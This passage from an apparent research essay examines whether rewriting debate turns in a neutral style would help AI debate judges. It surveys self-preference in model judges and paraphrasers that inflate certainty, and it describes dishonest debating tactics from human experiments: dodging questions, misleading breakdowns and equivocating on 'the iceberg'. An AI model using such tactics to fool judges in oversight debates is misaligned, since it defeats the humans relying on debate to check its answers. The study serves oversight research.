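The third argument is that the most effective dishonest tactics would survive a change of style. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI, describes several of these tactics. People played both debaters and argued about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-text debates didn't work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

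Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They asked new questions to regain control of the discussion, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. A faithful paraphraser would preserve both the true claims and the misleading breakdown.

The researchers responded with a more structured format. Each round focused on one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge had only a narrow question to settle. Each argument could contain at most 250 characters. This format made it harder to change the subject, but short statements are often ambiguous.

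In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. Each step was defensible on one of these readings, but neither reading supported both steps. The debater could say it meant only the ice if the opponent questioned whether the displacement increased, then say it meant the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned whether the water would spill.

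Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from before it knew which step would be attacked, and quote the answer to the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask whether the displacement included the air. The answer shows which step is false, unless it is inconsistent, in which case it is evidence of dishonesty.

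In the formal version of the game, the method also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Rewording a turn doesn't give the debaters a new move like this.

A paraphraser could interfere with cross-examination. If it changed "the iceberg" to "the ice" to be plainer, it would commit the debater to a reading they never chose. If it made that change in one round but not the next, it would create an inconsistency that might make an honest debater lose. The answers would therefore have to be protected spans, and the house style would have to keep disputed terms exactly as the debaters wrote them.

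Supporters of rewriting can reply that it is compatible with a structured debate format. The OpenAI debaters were also people who had not trained over thousands of debates, and they wrote a few hundred characters at a time, which left little room for rhetorical flourishes. The experiments could therefore easily have understated the effect of style. The evidence for the structured format is itself informal. The researchers thought cross-examination looked promising, but they gave no accuracy figures for it and accepted that evasive answers might defeat it.

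A house style might even make evasion easier to see by requiring each rewrite to begin with the debater's answer to the opponent's last question, or with a note that the debater didn't answer. That would help a judge who had lost track of the questions. But the paraphraser would then have to decide what counts as an answer, which would give it far more influence than rewording does.

### Errors added by the paraphraser

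The last argument is that the rewriter makes mistakes of its own. Even if rewriting corrects some verdicts, it will make others wrong by dropping a qualification or making an objection less clear. The following example compares the two effects using invented numbers.

Suppose that in 100 debates without a paraphraser, the judge decides 75 correctly and 25 wrongly, and that style causes 10 of the wrong verdicts. Each debate has six turns, and rewriting may introduce a serious error into any of them. The judge then wrongly decides one in three of the debates that contain such an error. The proportion is no higher because some errors help the side that should win and others don't affect the verdict.

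Let $e$ be the chance of a serious error in one turn, and assume that errors in different turns are independent. The chance of at least one in a debate is $1-(1-e)^6$. If the paraphraser corrects a fraction $f$ of the 10 verdicts that style got wrong, it breaks even when

$$10f = \frac{75}{3}\left[1-(1-e)^6\right].$$

| Chance of a serious error per turn | Correct verdicts spoiled | Style-related mistakes it must correct to come out ahead |
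|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 2 of 10 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 3 of 10 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 7 of 10 |

At an error rate of 2%, about one debate in nine contains a serious error. The paraphraser still prevents more wrong verdicts than it causes if it corrects three of the ten that style caused. But if style had caused only two, the paraphraser would do more harm than good even if it corrected both. The case for rewriting depends as much on how often style decides debates as on how accurate the paraphraser is, and nobody has measured either in debates between trained models. The calculation leaves out the occasional error that turns a wrong verdict into a right one, which would slightly reduce the number of corrections the paraphraser needs to make.

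A supporter of rewriting might accept the arithmetic but object to counting every verdict equally. In training, debaters would learn to exploit mistakes caused by style, making them more common, while random rewriting errors should mostly average out. On this view, a paraphraser could be worth using in training even if it only corrected as many verdicts as it made wrong on a fixed set of debates. The argument fails if the rewriting errors follow a pattern, such as regularly dropping "probably", because debaters could learn to exploit that too.

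A paraphraser also does more harm by leading judges to accept wrong answers than by leading them to reject correct ones. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. In their successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by giving judges a specific reason to reject wrong answers. The worst rewriting error would therefore be to blur a valid objection. If a paraphraser had reduced the critic's point about the tree to "the code fails on some small inputs", the judge would have lost the formula that showed why the solution was wrong.

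## How completely rewriting removes style and hides the author

The break-even calculation depends on $f$, the fraction of style-related mistakes that a paraphraser corrects. Nobody has measured $f$ in a debate, but researchers have studied how well software can change a text's style and whether model judges still favour their own writing after someone rewords it.

### Changing style while keeping content

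Text style transfer means changing how a text is written while keeping what it says, for example by making an informal message formal. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) lists the three usual measures of success: style accuracy (how well the result matches the target style), content preservation (how much of the original meaning survives), and fluency (how naturally it reads).

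A rewriter can do well on some of these measures by giving up on another. Returning the text unchanged keeps all the content but doesn't change the style. The paper warns that replacing the text with random sentences already written in the target style can inflate style scores, even though this loses the original content. The measures also conflict because many words carry both style and content, as "undeniable" did in the bridge debate.

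Steering a language model too strongly towards a style makes its text less fluent. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) steered a model towards the word sequences typical of a chosen set of texts and measured perplexity. High perplexity means that a model predicts a text poorly, often because the text is garbled. With *Don Quixote* as the target, weak steering lowered perplexity from 43 to 21, but strong steering raised it above 1,500. This method is crude, and a paraphraser working from written instructions is unlikely to produce gibberish, so its main trade-off is between style and content.

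*HyperStyler* (2026) tested that trade-off with human annotators. Several systems rewrote texts to match a particular author's style. The annotators judged whether the rewrite or the original was closer to that style, and rated how well the rewrite kept the meaning.

| System | Style score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| ParaGuide | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| GPT5.4 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
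| TinyStyler | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| HyperStyler | 0.61 | 1.15 |

ParaGuide kept the most content but changed style the least, while Llama 3.1 changed style much more and kept the least content. TinyStyler and HyperStyler, which are built for this task, did fairly well on both. Judging by GPT5.4's score, annotators preferred its rewrite to the original less than half the time. Imitating a particular author is harder than following written rules such as "no bold type", so a general-purpose model should do better with a house style than it did here.

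It is also hard to tell how well a rewrite has worked. In the human evaluation for *AuthorMix* (2026), another style-transfer system, raters agreed only weakly about meaning (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and hardly at all about style (0.11). Their style ratings were also unrelated to the automatic style score. A developer can count capitals and bold type, but should be wary of any single number for how neutral a turn sounds. Testing whether changes in wording still change the judge's verdict would be more informative.

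### Neutralising subjective text

Rewriting arguments in a neutral house style resembles "neutralizing", which *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) defined as making a text more neutral while otherwise keeping its meaning similar. The paper took its examples from Wikipedia, where editors revise sentences to give them a neutral point of view. Each revision provides a biased sentence and a neutral version, which a model can learn from.

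*Seeing Like an AI* (2024) gave language models Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to spot biased sentences and fix them with minimal changes. The instructions covered several kinds of bias, including framing bias, which comes from loaded words such as "pilfered from" in place of "based on", and epistemological bias, which comes from wording that subtly makes a claim more or less believable. The models were also instructed to attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

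These rules suit an encyclopedia better than a debate. If one debater accuses the other of using stolen data, replacing "pilfered" with "based on" deletes the accusation. The judge also has to assess wording that affects believability, since saying that a survey "proves" something is a stronger claim than saying that it "suggests" it. A house style for debate would have to neutralise only words that make no claim about the dispute.

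The closest quantitative test is still Priest's study of consumer complaints. A neutral rewrite nearly closed the gap between education levels for one deciding system but not for the other.

### When authorship matters in a debate

Rewriting might also hide which model wrote a turn. This matters if the judge favours its own text. One possible cause of this self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others. A judge may similarly favour text from models in its own family.

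The model of judging in *Beyond the Surface* shows when this affects a debate. Let $\delta$ be the difference in quality between debater A's argument and debater B's, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the judge's bias towards each author. The chance that A wins is

$$\sigma(\delta + b_A - b_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If both debaters are copies of the same model, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are equal and cancel, even if the judge is from the same family. This was roughly the case when Kenton and colleagues had two copies of a Gemini model debate before a smaller Gemini judge. Their baseline had no opponent, so any preference for Gemini's prose would not have cancelled and could have raised the reward for every solution.

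If only one debater belongs to the judge's model family, the bias remains. Suppose it adds 0.4 to that debater's log-odds of winning. When the arguments are equally good, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. When its argument is far better, with $\delta = 3$, the chance rises only from 95% to 97%. Self-preference therefore matters most in close debates between different companies' models.

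Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared their rankings with those of outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The rest must come from the wording or content of the answers.

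Names may matter more in cooperative debate, where models exchange answers to agree on one, with no separate judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that told each model which answer was its own. They found that models gave in to their peers far more often than they clung to their own answers. A judge in an adversarial debate has not given an answer of its own, so this result is weak evidence about how judges behave.

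### Whether judges recognise their own text

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 2,000 short texts. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. If judges are this poor at identifying authors, a paraphraser may have little recognition to prevent.

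A debate judge reads two texts side by side, which makes it easier for a model to recognise its own writing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better when they compared two texts than when they classified one. Much of this ability came from guessing, as models tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. They were usually right when the other text came from a weaker model, but fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. Even so, 21 of 23 model set-ups scored above chance once the researchers adjusted for the difference in strength.

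Some evidence suggests that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, and the models then chose it more often when asked which of two texts was better. But the questions about authorship and quality were nearly identical, so the models may partly have learned to pick their own text whatever the question.

Familiarity may also cause self-preference. A judge may favour any text it finds easy to predict, and its own text usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with equally predictable answers from other models. Among the most predictable coding answers, its self-preference ratio was still 1.48, where 1 means no bias. For health questions it was only 1.03. By giving both debaters equally familiar wording, a paraphraser might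 therefore remove most of the bias on some tasks and much less on others.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*Beyond the Surface* had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a shared style. It measured bias as the difference between how often a judge chose its own answers and how often a panel of other models chose them. If the judge picked its own answers 60% of the time and the panel picked them 55% of the time, the bias would be 5 percentage points. The researchers left DeepSeek-V3 out of the panel when they tested its rewrites. Rewriting removed a larger share of the bias for two Llama judges than for the two Qwen judges.

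| Judge | Shared style | Bias before | Bias after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | "Attractive" | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "Attractive" | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The Llama models were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The paper suggests that the content of the answers may explain the remaining bias. It plots numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting to check that the meaning was kept, and the two sets largely overlap. Such a plot could easily miss a dropped "probably", so some of the change in bias may reflect small changes in content.

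Mahbub and Feng (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a reason for each choice. Each model then acted as a judge, comparing its own answer with a competitor's. The researchers focused on harmful self-preference, in which the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one.

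An outside model first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mistral-Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi-K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The swap also affected judges much more when the altered answer was their own than when they were comparing two other models' answers.

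But correcting a bias can also make a judge get some verdicts wrong that it would have gotten right. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3, which had shown strong harmful self-preference, lost 2.8 points.

They then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

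Mahbub and Feng conclude that agreement replaced style as the basis for the judge's preference. Once both answers sounded alike, the judge could still tell them apart by their content, and it preferred the one it agreed with. A paraphraser cannot remove this preference without changing the debater's position. A developer would not want to remove it entirely, because a judge has to use its own beliefs about what is true. The difficulty is getting the judge to give up those beliefs when the side it disagrees with has the better argument.

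Another of their tests shows that wording still matters. They paired the competitor's correct choice with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with a reason written by the competitor. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the correct choice when the reason was in their own words, but the two weaker judges did not.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in who did the rewriting, which answers they rewrote and what the answers were about.

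| Experiment | Who rewrote | What they rewrote | Task | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Surface* | Outside model | Both answers | Open-ended instructions | Fell |
| Mahbub and Feng, two-word swap | Outside model | Judge's answer | Reading comprehension | Fell |
| Mahbub and Feng, paraphrase | Judge | Competitor's answer | Reading comprehension | Rose |
| Mahbub and Feng, code restyling | Outside model | Judge's answer | Programming | Mostly fell |

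Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Two good answers to an open-ended request may differ mainly in presentation, so a shared style removes much of the difference between them. In the reading test, the answers gave different options, and the judge had already chosen one of those options. Debate is closer to the reading test because the debaters always defend opposing answers.

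Rewriting only one answer also makes the paraphrase result harder to interpret. If the paraphrase lost some of the competitor's reasoning, the judge would have had a good reason to prefer its own untouched answer. The human quality check used the two-word swaps, so it does not rule this out. Rewriting both answers would spread any loss more evenly, but Mahbub and Feng did not test that.

To keep the content the same in their programming experiment, the researchers had an outside model restyle the judge's code and kept only versions that gave the same output on every test. They again looked at cases where the judge's solution was wrong and the competitor's was right. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose against five of six competitors, from 22.7% to 54.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 39.0% to 50.0% against GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-70B improved against three and did not change against the others.

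However, the restyling probably did not work by preventing recognition. Llama-3.3-70B never recognised its own code when the competitor was Llama-3.2-1B, before or after the restyling, yet its accuracy against that model rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. Some samples also seem tiny, as that rise could be a single case out of six. The safest conclusion is that changing a program's style can alter the verdict even when its behaviour stays the same.

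### How much self-preference there is to remove

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, authorship did not explain its mistake.

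Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods exceeded this control. Roytburg and colleagues also reran Mahbub and Feng's reading test with three of its five judges.

| Judge | Probability given to its own wrong answer | Difference from other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |

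Of the three judges in the rerun, only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own errors. The other two judges were more easily fooled by other models' errors. This partly agrees with Mahbub and Feng, who found harmful self-preference only in their three larger models. Llama-4-Scout is one of those models, and the rerun did not use the other two larger models as judges.

The control also weakens the case for *Beyond the Surface*, but less severely. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the open-ended requests used in that paper's style test, five of eight judges still favoured their own answers, though the bias was usually much smaller than first estimated. If self-preference comes mostly from difficulty with hard questions, rewriting will do little to reduce it, just as it did little for the misjudged answers in *RealMath-Eval*.

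Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. Five models had chosen between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five preferred model-written text, and they chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than other models chose it, a difference that could easily be chance. An advantage of 3.4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data.

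Żatuchin found a much larger advantage, 14.8 points, in an earlier experiment where models chose between a retrieved passage and one that a model had written to answer a question. A model's own passage in that experiment also matched its existing beliefs. The result fits Mahbub and Feng's view that judges favour text they agree with, though the experiment could not separate the effect of agreement from that of authorship.

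### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

The shared preference for model-written text would matter in a debate between a person and a model. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether paraphrasing removes it. They compared 550 pairs of essays, one by a person and one by a model, that made equivalent main arguments on the same public debate. They extracted the main claim from each essay and had automatic evaluators choose the better claim in each pair. Then they paraphrased the human claims sentence by sentence and repeated the comparison.

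| Evaluator | Debates favouring the model's claim | After paraphrasing the human claim |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 84% | 78% |
| ArmoRM | 78% | 85% |
| Gemini judge | 87% | 78% |

Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models, which score text to train other models. Paraphrasing reduced the preference slightly for two evaluators and increased it for the third. In the original comparison, a single Gemini model had extracted the claims from both the human and the model essays, so all the claims were already in one model's words. The evaluators still strongly preferred the claims from the model essays.

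Equivalent claims are not identical, which may be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to give general, hedged reasons while people gave more concrete ones, and their main claims may differ in a similar way. Paraphrasing may also have made some of the human claims worse. A fourth evaluator, trained to judge creative writing, had no clear preference until the human claims were paraphrased, and then favoured the models' claims in 64% of debates. Paraphrasing both sides' claims would have been a fairer test.

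A paraphrase can also preserve a surprising amount of evidence about who wrote the original. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers and retrained the classifier on the rewritten versions.

| Version of the answers | Correct identifications |
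|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 20% |

The summary hid the author best, but presumably lost detail. With four smaller models, the author could still be identified with 91.4% accuracy when the models were told to write in plain text, and with 92.2% accuracy when their answers were paraphrased. Limiting these models to 100 words, the limit Carro and colleagues set for each turn, left accuracy at 93.0%. Sun and colleagues infer that models differ in what they say as well as in how they say it. For example, they describe ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and Claude's as more concise.

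*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) seems to contradict this. It found that paraphrasing changed style much more than content, and that classifiers often attributed the paraphrased text to the model that paraphrased it. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrased text, so it could learn which traces survive. *A Ship of Theseus* also found that a language model's first paraphrase had by far the largest effect. Running a paraphraser twice would therefore hide little more, and could introduce more mistakes.

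A judge has had no such training, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that it would identify authors much less reliably. But it can be biased without identifying the author if it responds to the same differences in detail or emphasis that the classifier picked up.

### What an unrelated paraphraser could achieve

A paraphraser from a different model family than the judge and both debaters should remove nearly all the formatting and most of the emphatic language. It would also make the two sides' wording about equally familiar to the judge. A paraphraser from one debater's family might not, because models pull text towards their own style, so it would probably change that debater's turns less than the opponent's.

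If only one debater comes from the same model family as the judge, the best available estimate is that rewriting would remove 30% to 60% of the judge's self-preference. This range comes from the four judges in *Beyond the Surface*, where the answers did not oppose each other as debaters' arguments do. The reduction in a debate could well be smaller, because more of the judge's preference would come from agreeing with one side. Rewriting by an unrelated model would not remove that agreement, and that model may itself favor one side.

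If the debaters are copies of the same model, there is little authorship bias to remove, and the paraphraser's value depends on how much tone and formatting affect the judge. Even when the debaters differ, a developer worried only about self-preference could more simply choose judges unrelated to either debater, without rewriting the debate. Mahbub and Feng recommend not using a model to judge its own answers, and combining the votes of several judges.

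## Whether rewriting keeps hedges and expressed certainty

In the bridge debate, the bad rewrite dropped "probably". Removing a hedge like this leaves the debater with a stronger claim to defend, which can change who is right.

Suppose one debater writes that deep pitting may cause a bridge hanger to fail, and the opponent names a badly pitted hanger that has held for thirty years. The exception doesn't weaken the argument, because "may" allows for it. But if the rewrite states that deep pitting causes hangers to fail, a judge who takes this as a rule will think the opponent has disproved it. The rewrite has changed which debater deserves to win the point, even though the evidence is the same. If that claim is the only one still in dispute, dropping "may" can decide the debate.

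Adding a hedge can do as much damage as removing one. If a critic writes that a proof divides by zero in its second step, and the rewrite changes "divides" to "may divide", the judge has less reason to reject the proof.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change expressed certainty when they rewrite a text and ought to keep its meaning. Let $c(x)$ be how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. For an original $a$ and its rewrite $P(a)$, the change is

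$$\delta = c(P(a)) - c(a).$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original, and a negative $\delta$ means that it sounds less sure. The distortion rate is the share of texts for which $\delta$ is not zero:

$$\text{distortion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0].$$

$c$ is hard to measure one text at a time. One classifier the researchers tried gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. So the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, without telling it which was the original, and pick one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It made each comparison twice, once in each order, and they counted a pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts.

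To check the method, 129 annotators judged a sample of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly with each other (about 0.25 out of 1). GPT-5.4 mini's answers correlated better with the average human answer (0.47) than a typical annotator's did (0.34), so it is a reasonable stand-in for a group of readers. But it sometimes finds changes that nobody intended. In an earlier trial with a similar prompt, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had meant to be equally certain, so some of the distortion they measured is probably noise.

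### Rates for single sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers had selected for uncertain wording. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simple language for patients. The table gives the distortion rate for each task.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
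|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

In one paraphrase, Gemini wrote that the happiness of having a child "is" strongest the first time, where the original had "may be". Claude turned a prediction that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat into a report that they had "significantly reduced" it.

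Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs where one text was clearly more certain than the other, the rate for the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. That is still high for a paraphraser, because a turn contains several sentences, and in the earlier break-even calculation a 5% chance of a serious error per turn was enough to cancel most of the benefit.

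The figures for scientific paraphrases may be too pessimistic, however, because the prompt told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original. Following this instruction means replacing "may", whereas a paraphraser working to a house style could keep it. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the rates were lower. Belem and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. A model was probably trained on similar scientific claims and may reuse their familiar, more confident wording, but it has no information about a particular patient's lungs.

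### Which way certainty moves

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen did this, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty roughly equally often. On the X-ray sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often than it lowered it.

The style of the rewrite strongly affected expressed certainty. Averaged over the five models, plain paraphrases of scientific findings became more certain in 26.7% of cases and less certain in 23.9%, while news versions became more certain in 39.7% and less certain in 24.6%. Claude and Gemini often adopted the phrasing of science journalism, such as "Researchers have discovered". When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to news texts that people had written about these findings, certainty differed from the original in only 23.9%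 of cases, though those writers had not received the same instructions. A house style that demands short declarative sentences could also make claims sound more certain.

Even a model that raises and lowers certainty equally often can distort a debate. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged scientific findings, and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a text that already sounds completely certain can't sound more certain. But in a debate, these changes would make a cautious side and a confident side sound more alike, and the judge would have one less way to tell which had overclaimed.

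Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, presumably because hedges are easy to cut. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty about half the time.

### Whole passages and repeated rewriting

Debate turns are longer than single sentences, and models changed certainty less often when they rewrote whole documents. They changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% of the sentences in 800 X-ray reports. In the abstracts, they raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it, a greater imbalance than in single sentences. Nobody has checked these measurements for whole documents against human readers.

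A low error rate per claim can still affect most turns. If a turn makes six claims and the errors are independent, the rates for abstracts imply a 62% to 82% chance that at least one claim changes in certainty. The rates for X-ray reports imply an 11% to 26% chance.

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in all. Nearly all the distortion of the scientific findings came from the first paraphrase, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in a still later one. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words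 as the scientific findings, which may have left more for later paraphrases to remove.

A debate could produce such chains in two ways. First, when a rewrite fails its check, the paraphraser might revise that rewrite instead of starting again from the original turn, and each attempt may add certainty. Second, debaters might read the rewritten transcript and repeat their earlier claims from it. The paraphraser would then rewrite its own wording in every round, which could also add certainty. Starting from the original turn each time prevents only the first problem.

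### Larger models and decoding settings

The researchers gave the news task to larger models from three of the families to test whether stronger paraphrasers preserve hedges better.

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
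| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models raised certainty less often, but the larger Gemini model did not. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so a developer can't assume that every paraphraser errs in the same direction. GPT-5.4 mini judged certainty. A classifier trained on older data ranked the GPT models in the same order, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 mini was lenient towards its own family. On X-ray paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better.

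Making the model's output less random did not help either. Greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word, raised distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found the opposite for summaries. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were 76% lower with randomness at its lowest setting. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a developer would have to test the setting on the paraphraser itself.

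### Lost limits in other kinds of text

A claim's strength also depends on which people and what period it covers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts they summarised to see whether the conclusions had become broader. One trial had found that the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The original sentence limited its claim through its past tense, its time limit and its comparison with a placebo, so the summary could broaden the claim without removing a hedge such as "may" or "probably".

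DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst at keeping certainty in Belem and colleagues' news task. Human experts' summaries of medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles, so it is possible to shorten such texts without broadening their conclusions. Many of the broader claims were generics, which are sentences like "Children like sweets" that leave out whether they mean some, most or all children. In a debate, one exception might seem to refute a generic, even though the debater's claim was narrower.

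*Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports heavier losses in clinical documents. When models summarised or revised these documents and kept a clinical finding, they preserved its original level of uncertainty only 34% to 46% of the time. Otherwise, they almost always turned hedged wording into a definite statement rather than shifting it slightly. Belem and colleagues found rates of only 2% to 5% for whole X-ray reports, but they counted every sentence, and most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions with no uncertainty to lose. The rate among hedged claims is more useful to a debate designer because those are the claims a rewrite can strengthen.

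Tight word limits probably make rewrites lose more qualifications. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), models passed information to one another in messages compressed to 25 words. These messages often dropped the limits and conditions attached to the information but mostly kept the operational facts, in different words. A paraphraser cutting a 300-word turn to 100 words might likewise keep a debater's claims and drop the conditions on them.

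The cause of the shift towards certainty is unclear. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models tend to answer questions without expressing doubt and, when they do mark their certainty, overuse words that strengthen a claim. Training on human preferences may encourage this, since raters tend to penalise hedging. Belem and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but note that nobody has tested it for rewriting. They found no meaningful link between the shifts and a model's own beliefs about a claim.

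### Telling the paraphraser to keep hedges

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for the scientific texts. The first two, to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything, reduced distortion somewhat but left the bias towards certainty in place. The third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions, and the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

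Balanced errors are better for training than one-sided ones, but a judge deciding a single debate would still read many claims that were stated too strongly or too weakly. The averages also don't show whether the models continued to make hedged claims more confident and confident claims less so. If they did, the errors would not average out when one side habitually hedged more than the other.

Vaguer instructions can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of an overly broad conclusion nearly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The prompt didn't mention scope or tense, so the models may not have treated a broader claim as an inaccuracy. In *Possible or Definite?*, a more guarded prompt raised the share of findings that kept their level of uncertainty to 56–63% in summaries. The gains were smaller when the models revised a document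 for patients.

A developer could instead treat hedges as protected spans, which would have kept "probably" in the bridge debate. This would miss some changes, because verbs and tenses express much of a text's certainty. When Claude rewrote one scientific source as news, it changed the claim that studies "provide evidence" for a treatment to the claim that scientists "have discovered" its effect. Protecting every verb that expresses some certainty would leave the paraphraser with little to rewrite.

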